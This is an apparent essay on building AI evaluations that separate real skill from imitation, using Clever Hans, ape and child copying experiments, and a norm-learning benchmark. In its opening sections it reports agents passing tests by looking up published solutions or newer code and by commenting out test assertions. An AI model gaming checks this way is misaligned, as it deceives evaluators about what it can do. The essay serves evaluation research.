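# Designing AI evaluations that require a skill rather than imitation

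## What it takes for a test to require a skill

To evaluate an AI system, people give it tasks, score its output, and treat the score as evidence of what it can do. The score is evidence of a skill only if a system without that skill would probably have scored worse. Tests that meet this condition are hard to design for language models, because the models learn from vast amounts of human text and can often reproduce a right answer that somebody else worked out. Psychologists had the same difficulty with animals more than a century ago, and their standard example is a horse named Clever Hans.

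### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him in Berlin every day, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times for the numerator and then ten times for the denominator. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people observed a performance. They included a professor of psychology and a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals. Different members watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each of his hands. They saw no signal and declared that the case differed in principle from any known before.

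Pfungst exposed Hans by changing who knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, he describes experiments under a condition he called "procedure without knowledge", in which nobody present, including the questioner, knew the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right. When he had to read numerals off cards, he scored 8% when nobody knew the answer and 98% when the questioner did.

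Tests with blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could and 6% when he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up by a barely visible amount, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Hans was very good at reading posture, but the questioners did all the arithmetic.

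### Skill, imitation and shortcuts

A skill is a method for getting right results over a range of tasks, including tasks whose results the system has never seen. Imitation is producing the right output by reproducing something already available, such as a text, a demonstration, another agent's behaviour or an answer the system can look up, without using the skill under test. A shortcut is any way of passing a test without using the intended skill. Shortcuts include imitation, but also methods that involve no copying, such as sabotaging the scoring program.

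Success on many kinds of task does not by itself show that a system has a skill, because it could also come from a large store of answers. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper on capability and computational work, notes that a table of many answers can help across a large family of tasks, while a short method may help only within a narrow class. The same system may also have both. Learning from human text does not rule out skill, since a model may build a general method by recombining pieces it memorised. A correct answer demonstrates skill only if the system produced it during the test with such a method rather than from stored answers.

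Most of the systems at issue are agents, which are language models working in a loop. An agent chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and the grader is the program, second model or person that scores the attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the score as a measurement of the harness and model working together.

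That choice of boundary affects what counts as copying. Suppose a harness saves the solution to one task in a file and pastes it into the prompt for a similar task later. The model has received the answer from outside, but the agent as a whole, which includes the harness, has reused its own earlier work. Sunehag makes the general point that whether a system "knows" something can depend on where the evaluator draws the boundary, so the evaluator has to draw it before the run and keep it fixed.

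A language model agent can copy from four places:

- **Training text.** The model may have read the test item and its answer, or a close relative of them, before anyone ran the test.
- **Examples in the prompt.** If the instructions include worked solutions, the model can reuse their form, or even their content, on the new item.
- **Other agents in view.** Where several agents share a setting, one of them can do what the others do. Hans took his answers from the people in front of him.
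- **Answers reachable during the run.** An agent with internet access can look for the solution. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found models doing this on cybersecurity exercises, where they turned up published walkthroughs.

A precaution against one source of answers does little about the others. A question written after a model was trained cannot be in its training text, but the model may still find the answer online or get it from another agent in the test.

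### Two conditions for a valid test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, similarly says that the tasks and scoring in an AI evaluation must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model. This aim is sound but hard to check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into two conditions, which form the basis of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use tests of agents.

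- **Task validity:** the agent can complete the task if and only if it has the intended skill.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact completed the task.

A test has task validity if an agent completes the task exactly when it has the skill, and outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent completes the task. If both hold, the grader reports success exactly when the agent has the skill, which is what someone reading a score wants.

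Task validity can fail while outcome validity holds, or the reverse, and SWE-bench Verified provides an example of each. The benchmark gives an agent a reported bug from a real software project, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. Hamin and Edelman found runs in which the agent had looked up a newer version of the project's code and used it to pass. If the agent simply copies the fix from there, outcome validity holds because the bug is gone and the tests pass correctly. Task validity fails because the agent completed the task without working out what was wrong. In other runs, the agent commented out the assertions, the lines that check whether a result is correct. Outcome validity failed in those runs because the grader reported success on a task the agent had not completed. Task validity still held because actually repairing the bug required the skill.

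Whether the task or the grader is at fault can depend on how the designer describes the task. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Its grader accepts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity, which is correct if the task is "leave the booking as it is", because the idle agent completed it without knowing the ticket rules. If the task is "recognise that the rules forbid this, and refuse", the idle agent didn't complete it and the grader was wrong to pass it. A designer who defines completion in writing before building the grader will at least know which part to repair.

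Sunehag calls a test sound when every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete when every output that meets the goal passes. For example, a task might be to write a program that computes some function, with a test that checks a few inputs. This test is not sound, because a program that stores the right values for those inputs and returns a wrong default for others will pass. It is complete, because any correct program would pass too.

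An unsound test is a bigger problem when passing it without meeting the goal takes less work than passing it and meeting the goal. In that case, on Sunehag's analysis, every run that passes with the least work misses the goal, so selecting systems for efficient passing would select for the shortcut. A test can also fail a system that meets the goal. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, served the customer better than the expected solution would have, and failed the test as written.

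Even a perfectly sound grader doesn't solve the copying problem. If an agent copies a correct repair from a newer version of the code, the repair is still correct, and any sound check of the outcome will pass it. Better grading can therefore secure outcome validity, but task validity has to come from how the task is designed and run.

### Why the copier's pass rate matters

Real tests satisfy neither equivalence exactly. Skilled systems slip, and unskilled ones get lucky, so the useful question is how far a pass should move the evaluator's opinion. Bayes' rule answers it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the skill. Let s be the pass rate of systems that have it, and c the pass rate of copiers, systems that lack the skill and imitate. If those are the only two possibilities, then after a pass

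P(skill | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·c).

A pass multiplies the prior odds that a model has the skill by s/c, where s is the probability that a model with the skill passes and c is the probability that a model without it passes. With perfect task and outcome validity, s would be 1 and c would be 0. Shortcuts and graders that accept wrong answers raise c, while broken tasks and graders that reject correct answers lower s.

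Suppose a system is equally likely to be skilled or a copier, and skilled systems pass the test 90% of the time. If copiers pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is skilled from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If copiers pass 10% of the time and skilled systems still pass 90%, a pass raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

| Skilled pass rate | Copier pass rate | Probability of skill after a pass | Probability of skill after a fail |
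|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

As long as copiers pass 60% of the time, making the test easy enough that skilled systems never fail barely strengthens the evidence from a pass. On a hard test that skilled systems fail half the time, a pass is very strong evidence of the skill if copiers almost never pass. But a fail on the hard test is much weaker evidence that a system lacks the skill, as the last column shows. The result also depends on the prior, so if only one system in ten has the skill, a pass on the 90%/10% test raises the probability that a system has it to only 50%.

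More test items help only if copiers pass or fail them independently. Suppose 60% of copiers have seen the whole answer key and pass every item, while the rest pass none. A skilled system that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, will get ten out of ten only about 35% of the time. If a system is equally likely to be skilled or a copier before the test, a perfect score lowers the probability that it is skilled from 50% to about 37%.

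The same arithmetic explains why Clever Hans's public performances, however many there were, gave almost no information about whether the horse could add. When the questioner knew the sum, Hans passed 94% of the time without being able to add. A horse that could add would have done hardly any better, so s/c was close to 1. When nobody knew the sum, Hans's pass rate fell to 10%. A horse that could add correctly 94% of the time in both conditions would have been more than nine times as likely as Hans to pass the second test.

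### What a designer can do

A designer can lower the pass rate of systems that copy by making the copied answer wrong or by leaving nothing to copy. The only other option is to check afterwards how a system passed and discount any pass it got without using the skill. Pfungst used all three methods on the horse Clever Hans.

Oskar Pfungst tested whether the horse Clever Hans could add or was only following the questioner's movements by making the two methods produce different answers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. A horse that could add would have stopped at 7, so the error pointed to its cause. This design requires the tester to know what a copier would copy. If Hans had been taking his cue from somebody else in the courtyard, he might have tapped 7 and seemed able to add.

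Removing everything that could be copied avoids that guess, since in principle it blocks every source at once. In practice, sources are easy to overlook. The 1904 commission had already run a series in which von Osten did not know the answers, and Pfungst's stricter rule was that no one present could know them. Even so, when he asked Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, Hans got 4 right, and the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, happened to know those four. With more remote dates, neither the keeper nor Hans got any right. Blinders did not always work either. Von Osten's first ones were so small that in more than a third of the tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful tests.

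Checking afterwards means examining the process as well as the answer. Pfungst had one observer time the questioner's head movement with a stopwatch while another timed the horse's final step, to establish that the movement came first. An agent's process can be examined through its trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls and observations in one run. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI, which had too many traces for people to read, gave them to language models with a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark and a category for anything else. Such an audit can rescue a test that has already been run, but it tends to find what the auditor knows to look for. The 1904 commission was also an audit, and it missed the cue despite having thirteen attentive people and an expert in animal tricks. Hamin and Edelman therefore present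 their counts of cheating as lower bounds.

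## How experiments with children and animals separate copying from understanding

Pfungst made the questioner's cue disagree with the correct sum, which showed that Clever Hans was not adding. Psychologists who study apes and young children have a similar problem, but their subjects do learn a great deal by watching others and can say little or nothing about how they reached an answer. These researchers have therefore looked for situations in which a subject that only copies would behave differently from one that understands, even if both get the reward.

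### The puzzle box with a useless step

In research on social learning, "imitation" means copying a demonstrator's actions, whether or not the copier understands them, and "emulation" means getting the same result by one's own means. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, asked whether subjects switch between the two depending on how much of the cause and effect they can see.

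One experiment used two boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. Each box had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. The front hole led down a tube to a reward. The top hole was useless because a barrier inside the box stopped any tool from reaching the tube. A demonstrator struck the bolt, moved it aside and poked a metal rod into the top hole. Then she opened the door and used the same rod to pull the reward out of the front.

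Using the rod in the top hole is a decoy behaviour, an irrelevant action added to a test because a copier will reproduce it and a subject with the skill need not. Subjects can see that the rod hits the barrier and achieves nothing when the box is clear, but they can't tell which steps matter when it is opaque.

Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, each watched three demonstrations before their first try and one more before each of two further tries. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, they did the same with the other box. Sixteen children aged three and four, from two Scottish nurseries, went through nearly the same procedure with stickers instead of food. The measure was the share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole, and the medians were as follows.

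| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless step of poking the top hole, then mostly dropped it once the clear box let them see that it did nothing. Those who started with the clear box rarely copied the step, so practice doesn't explain the drop. They still left it out when they moved to the opaque box, apparently because they remembered what they had seen. The children copied the step about as often with either box.

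The tube was black and the food was wrapped in both boxes, so the chimpanzees with the clear box were not simply heading for food they could see. They also copied technique, at least in part. The door could be lifted or slid open, and the demonstrator lifted it for half the subjects and slid it for the rest. Chimpanzees who had seen it lifted did the same a median 96% of the time, while those who had seen it slid lifted it a median 33% of the time. So chimpanzees can imitate, and later work makes the contrast with children less sharp than it appears in the table. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* describes experiments in which chimpanzees showed a considerable capacity to copy local traditions.

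### Why children copy useless steps

Psychologists now call the children's behaviour overimitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have since found it in several cultures and in adults, but not in non-human primates.

The children may have wanted to please the experimenter. In a pilot study, children told her they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show how well they could do it. Horner and Whiten therefore had her tell each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then leave the room during each try while a hidden camera recorded. The children still poked the top hole, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in, which hid what they had done. *Social Learning in the Real-World* used the same kind of clear box with children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment,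 and they also overimitated, so a wish to please an experimenter can't fully explain the behavior.

*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* summarises another explanation, causal confusion, in which children wrongly think the useless step is necessary and copy it automatically. The mistake is understandable, since an adult who deliberately does something three times in a row usually has a reason. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment that gives this explanation some support. Children overimitated less when the demonstrator used different tools for the useless and the useful steps. Using the same tool for both, as Horner and Whiten's demonstrator did with a rod, may make the useless step look useful too.

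But children of this age are not generally bad at telling which actions matter. Horner and Whiten cite a study in which three- to five-year-olds correctly predicted which changes to an apparatus would affect how it worked. In another, by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action after the demonstrator said "Oops".

The "Oops" experiment fits a social explanation better. Children may copy whatever an adult does on purpose because they think that is how the thing is done. A child can learn to clink glasses before drinking without believing that it affects the drink. If children treat the top hole the same way, they are following what they take to be a convention, and their copying doesn't show whether they understand the rods and barriers. This explanation remains possible even if they still copy after the experimenter leaves the room, since people often follow conventions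 when they are alone.

Neither account seems sufficient alone. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied antisocial models as readily as prosocial ones, which is odd if they copy to fit in with people they like. But once they knew of more than one solution, they preferred to follow the prosocial model. Results from adults don't settle the matter either. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites findings that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, which would be hard to explain by a poor understanding of the boxes. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites evidence that adults imitate more like chimpanzees.

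### The goggles test

It is hard to test whether an animal understands what another can see, because what others see is closely tied to what they do. Suppose a chimpanzee takes food only when a rival's back is turned. It may understand that the rival can't see the food, or it may have learned that rivals who face food tend to grab it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that more experiments would not help as long as they relied on how subjects interpret regularities in behaviour. An animal that knows only the regularity would make the same choices.

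Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a way around this problem, now known as the goggles test. The test lets the animal learn a fact about seeing that it could have learned only from its own experience.

1. Chimpanzees put on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is opaque and the wearer can see through the other, but from outside they differ only in rim colour. Half the animals get the opposite pairing of colour and lens. None of them ever sees anybody else wearing goggles.
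2. Two trainers then stand by four containers. One trainer leaves the room while a third person hides food in a container. Each trainer points to a container, and the chimpanzee earns a reward by choosing the one indicated by the trainer who stayed.
3. On occasional test trials both trainers stay, and each puts on a different pair of goggles while the third person hides the food. On these trials the reward does not depend on whom the chimpanzee follows, so rewards can't teach it the answer.

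A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. One that looks for an open line between a person's eyes and the food can't tell which trainer to follow, because both trainers' eyes are covered. The only visible difference is rim colour, and the chimpanzee hasn't been able to learn what the colours mean from watching how people behave.

Few people have run the test. Vonk and Povinelli tried a version using buckets with opaque or see-through visors, and their chimpanzees failed. Meltzoff and Brooks had more success with 18-month-old infants. They gave one group ordinary blindfolds and another group trick blindfolds that the infants could see through. When a blindfolded experimenter then turned towards an object, infants who had worn the ordinary blindfolds followed her "gaze" less than those who had worn the trick ones.

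Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted the infant study for 25 chimpanzees at the sanctuary where Horner and Whiten had worked. On one day the chimpanzees learned that a face mask was opaque, and on another they learned that a mask with a different frame was see-through. The experimenter then held the mask to her own face and turned to one side. The chimpanzees looked to the same side in about 60% of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced.

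Chimpanzees did better in a contest over food. The experimenter sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach into one. One box had a solid lid. The other had a mesh lid that the experimenter could always see through, but that the chimpanzee could see through only when it was open. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose. The 18 animals chose the solid lid about 56% of the time, or between 13 and 14 of 24 trials, compared with the 12 expected from guessing.

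The preference was statistically significant for the group, but the evidence about any single chimpanzee is much weaker. Six of the 18 chose the solid lid more than half the time both against the mesh lid and in an easier version with a transparent one, but not by a significant margin. The control was also incomplete. With the experimenter out of the room, the chimpanzees no longer preferred the solid lid to the transparent one, but Karg and colleagues did not check whether they prefer a solid lid to a mesh one when nobody is watching.

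Kano (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, built the goggles test into a test of whether apes understand false beliefs. According to Cosmos' *Great apes may be smarter than we've given them credit for*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans first became familiar with a barrier that was opaque for one group and at least partly see-through for the other. They all then watched the same video, so the video could not explain a difference between the groups. Kano concluded that the apes used their own experience to anticipate what would happen. Dogs failed a comparable test in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

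The main objection is that an animal could pass without any idea of another mind. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* argues that an animal with enough experience of opaque barriers may learn that others do not interact with objects behind them. If it also knows which barrier is opaque, it will choose correctly. Karg and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which the chimpanzee imagines a line from the competitor's eyes to the food and checks whether anything solid is in the way. They reply that the chimpanzee would have to picture the mesh as it looks from the other side, an ability that correlates in children with understanding false beliefs. This is suggestive, but a correlation in children is weak evidence about chimpanzees.

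*Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* describes a stricter test for people, which uses two telescopes instead of goggles. Both have transparent lenses, but one bends light so that an object at a certain distance disappears from view. A rule about opaque barriers doesn't help, because neither telescope is opaque.

A failure is also hard to interpret. Most of the chimpanzees that ignored their experience of the mask later took part in the food contest, where the group seemed to use such experience. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a gaze quickly and almost automatically, since they lose nothing by looking. If so, the animals may have had an understanding that the mask experiment did not detect.

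### When copying is the best strategy

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) found that a capable subject may copy. *Why Copy Others?* describes their computer tournament on learning from others, which offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries.

The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours, a few with high payoffs and many with low ones, and the payoffs changed at random over time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

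- **Innovate:** the agent learned the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not know.
- **Observe:** the agent learned, with some error, what another agent was doing and what it earned.
- **Exploit:** the agent performed a behaviour it knew and collected the payoff.

Only the Exploit move earned a payoff, so agents earned nothing on turns they spent learning. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together.

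The winner, discountmachine, and the runner-up learned almost entirely by copying (the Observe move), although most theory at the time favoured a mixture of copying and individual learning. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only individually (the Innovate move), it came last among the finalists. Copying won even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage added no new behaviour to the agent's repertoire, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

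Copying paid because the other agents were showing their best behaviour. Suppose the average payoff is 1. Innovate then finds a behaviour worth 1 on average. With the exponential distribution of payoffs that the tournament used, an agent that knows n behaviours and performs the best of them earns on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

before any change in payoffs. That is 1.5 for an agent that knows two behaviours and about 2.3 for one that knows five. Whoever copies it gets the benefit of its search for the price of one move. When Rendell and colleagues altered the simulation so that copiers lost this advantage, copying did badly.

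A skilled agent therefore has good reason to copy when others know what they are doing. If a test contains only such situations, a skilled agent and a mere copier will behave alike and both pass. The test has to include conditions in which copying fails, and the tournament gives some idea of what they are.

Copying is a poor guide if the demonstrators are not doing what works best for the observer, as with the top hole of the puzzle box. It can also fail because the world has changed, which is why discountmachine gave less weight to older information. But a little change may not be enough to make copying fail. In a contest between the original discountmachine and the version limited to Innovate, the innovators gained a foothold only once each payoff's chance of changing in a given round reached 50%.

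Copying also does worse when everybody copies. The strategies that did best in competition tended to get the lowest payoffs when everyone in a population used them, because they depended on others to find new behaviours. Populations that learned only by copying got their new behaviours from errors in copying, and could not keep their payoffs high when the organisers removed those errors. The same copier could therefore look more capable among good innovators than among other copiers.

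### What each design controls for and leaves open

In the tournament, Innovate and Observe each took one turn, so copying did not win by being quicker. It is unclear how well the result carries over to settings where individuals recognise one another, because the tournament's agents could not choose whom to copy. Real people may also behave differently. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that people copied less than they should have in laboratory experiments by several groups.

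The goggles test prevents subjects from getting the answer from other individuals' past behaviour, but they could still pass by using a rule about barriers. Heyes (2015) still recommends the test, combined with inanimate control stimuli and trials on species that are unlikely to understand minds. If such a species passed as often as chimpanzees do, that would show the test has a shortcut. Testing these species gives a direct estimate of how often subjects without the skill pass, which a designer otherwise has to guess.

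The puzzle box separates copying the demonstrator's steps from working out which ones are needed, because a subject can get the reward with or without using the top hole. A subject that skips this useless step has probably understood something about the box, but one that copies it may have understood just as much. Horner and Whiten gave the chimpanzees two further tests of what they knew. In one, the chimpanzees chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch the food, and were right a median 80% of the time. In the other, a transparent barrier blocked one of two rewards, and they were right 75% of the time. Chance was 50% in both tests. The children did not take either test, although their copying was harder to explain.

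## Social norm tests in which copying the group fails

Children who copied the useless step of the puzzle box may have taken it for a convention, which interfered with a test about rods and barriers. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can learn conventions, where copying is even harder to distinguish from the skill. A convention can be arbitrary, so an agent can't derive it from how the world works. It has to watch what the group does and find out which parts are required.

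### Norms, sanctions and normative competence

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. A test needs a definition that someone can check by observation, so *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, which the group backs with visible sanctions. A sanction is any response that penalises somebody's behaviour. It can be as mild as mockery or criticism, or as severe as exclusion from the group.

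Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University defines normative competence as the ability to work out and follow a group's unwritten rules. *Building AI for the democratic matrix* (2026), an essay she wrote with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides this ability into detecting a sanction, attributing it to the behaviour that provoked it, and adjusting later behaviour. Attribution is often the hard part. A new employee who arrives at a meeting late, in a T-shirt and eating a sandwich will notice the disapproving looks, but she still has to work out which of the three caused them.

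According to the essay, an observer can infer a group's unstated rules from what people reliably do without punishment and from what they avoid or get punished for. Conformity alone is ambiguous. If everybody in an office wears black shoes, black shoes may be compulsory or merely popular, and only the reaction to somebody in brown shoes will show whether there is a rule. A fair norm test therefore has to let the newcomer see what happens when somebody departs from the usual behaviour.

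### Why copying passes an ordinary norm test

Many tests of social knowledge ask about familiar situations, and Li and colleagues point out that models may have learned the relevant norms from their training text. Other setups put the norms in the prompt, so the model has to apply them but not discover them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, a judge model receives a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, then decides whether the actions break any of the norms.

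An arbitrary, unstated rule removes both sources of answers, but the newcomer can still copy the other agents. If they all follow the rule, a newcomer that copies them will follow it too, without knowing it exists.

In an invented example, an office kitchen's only rule is that clean mugs go on the top shelf, and people tell off anyone who uses the lower shelf. A newcomer has once seen someone told off for this. In some versions of the test, everybody also taps the counter after putting a mug away, as a decoy. Nobody minds if a person forgets to tap, and the newcomer has seen that too.

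| Condition | Copier of the majority | Learner of the rule | Who follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy: everybody uses the top shelf | Uses the top shelf | Uses the top shelf | Both |
| Decoy: everybody uses the top shelf and taps | Uses the top shelf and taps | Uses the top shelf and need not tap | Both |
| Majority breaks the rule: most people use the lower shelf and get told off | Uses the lower shelf | Uses the top shelf | Only the learner |

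Without a decoy, a newcomer who copies the group passes as often as one who has learned the rule, so a pass is no evidence of the skill. Adding tapping as a decoy doesn't help if the tester only checks where the mugs end up. She also has to count the taps, or make tapping so slow that a newcomer who taps can't finish in time. Even then, a newcomer who taps may have learned the rule, since if tapping has no downside, it is a sensible precaution for anyone unsure whether it matters.

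The copier breaks the rule only when the majority does. In that condition, people must keep objecting to use of the lower shelf. Otherwise, using it would become permissible under the definition above, and a competent newcomer could use it too.

### How NormGym works

NormGym is a simulated community on a grid, with ten layouts based on public places such as a café, a bank and a library. One agent, the newcomer, runs on the model under test. Each episode has six to ten agents including the newcomer, and the community follows one hidden norm. There are 50 norms in four families:

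- **Access (12 norms):** where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- **Procedure (11 norms):** how or when agents may move. For example, they may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination (16 norms):** the shape of the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- **Allocation (11 norms):** who may use what. For example, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door.

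The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't retrieve them from training text. The simulation lets agents make forbidden moves and then marks the offender with a red cross for one step, so a newcomer can't find the norm by testing which moves the program blocks.

The background agents use a planning algorithm that finds the most efficient route to each agent's goal without breaking the norm. During the learning phase, one member of the community instead uses a planner that ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe some violations.

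Learning takes 200 steps in the café. At each step, the newcomer receives an image of the room and a text listing everybody's position and the newcomer's current goal. The prompt states that red crosses mark violations and that the newcomer should infer the group's norm. The newcomer then moves one cell or waits, and writes its best guess at the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1. It has two goals in each visit, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal it reaches and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each norm violation.

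Suppose the hidden norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom door. The newcomer sees one agent leave on the left and another on the right, and neither gets a cross. That rules out "everyone must leave on the left" and "everyone must leave on the right". Then the agent that ignores the norm leaves through the bottom door and gets a cross. The newcomer can then infer the right rule without having broken it.

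After the learning phase, the model's last stated belief goes into the prompt for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. It can't revise the belief. The main measure is joint success, which for one episode is

Joint = 1 if the newcomer completes both goals and commits no violations, and 0 otherwise.

The score includes the goals because an agent can avoid breaking any rule by never moving. Li and colleagues saw this problem when they also trained simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from points alone. One type completed all its café tasks when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but its task success fell to 10.7% with the penalties, and in about a fifth of episodes it did nothing but wait.

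In the test episodes, the shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so no agent can pass just because the norm never conflicted with its route. For the bottom-door norm, the newcomer has to take a seat close to that door before leaving. A planner that ignores norms completes every task but scores 0% on joint success.

This construction stops an ignorant agent from passing by luck, but copying would still work well for many of the norms. All background agents follow the norm in the test episodes, so a newcomer could follow them out of a permitted door. Some norms do defeat crude copying. If the rule assigns doors by shirt colour, an orange agent that follows a mostly green crowd to the bottom door breaks it. If agents may move only on even turns, a newcomer that repeats what the others did one turn earlier will move on odd turns and break the rule constantly.

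### What the models learned

Li and colleagues tested seven language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent | Joint success, café | Joint success, unseen layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
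| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of café episodes when it had to learn the norm and 9.3% when the prompt stated it. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the norm rather than from trouble moving around the café. The small drop in unseen layouts suggests that what the better models did learn was not tied to the café's floor plan.

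To check that people could solve the tasks, Li and colleagues tested 50 people on two norms each, from a random set of 25, and reported the best human performance on each norm. These best scores averaged 88.0%, which shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but not how well a typical person does. Each norm had four attempts on average. If each attempt were simply a pass or fail, people who passed only 41% of the time would still produce at least one pass on 1 − 0.59⁴ = 88% of norms. Comparing the 88.0% with Claude Opus 5's 55.3% therefore doesn't show that people are better.

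The models' stated beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking norms and getting crosses. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief for 56 steps was that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after getting a cross itself.

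Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to learn from other people's conduct. That may be right, but the test harness could have contributed to the poor results. The prompts in the paper's appendix describe the newcomer's own violations in words and keep up to five older ones in memory. Another agent's violation appears as a red cross in the image for a single step, and the memory records where the other agents stood but not whether they got a cross. A model that missed the cross, or didn't mention it in its reasoning, could not check it later.

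Training on the skill helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, so it couldn't pass by memorizing the training norms. The best version learned both to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It judged 83.6% of moves correctly, but its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Seeing what happened to other agents still barely changed its beliefs.

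### The decoy test in NormGym

To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded by imitation, Li and colleagues reran the eight norms on which it had passed every test episode. They added a decoy, a behaviour that every background agent showed but that was unrelated to the norm and never drew a sanction. The agents all left by the same door in tests of procedure norms and paused after every move in tests of access and allocation norms. The grader still checked only the real norm.

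The model kept its 100% joint success on six of the eight norms. Its score fell on the other two, which each forbid a particular door, but the paper does not give the size of the drop. The model never named the decoy, "move once, then wait", as the norm. For the bottom door, however, it inferred false rules about queueing and giving way from the decoy's pauses, and missed the rule about the door. The paper says the other failure was of a different type but does not describe it.

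Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation does not generally explain the model's success. The test is weaker evidence for this than the result of six out of eight might seem, mainly because a copier could also have kept a perfect score. A newcomer that paused after every move would break no access norm. It would take about twice as long, but the grid is only 11 by 15 cells and the limit is 100 steps, so it would often finish in time. This is the same situation as the tapping in the invented kitchen. The relevant measure is how often the newcomer itself paused, which joint success doesn't include.

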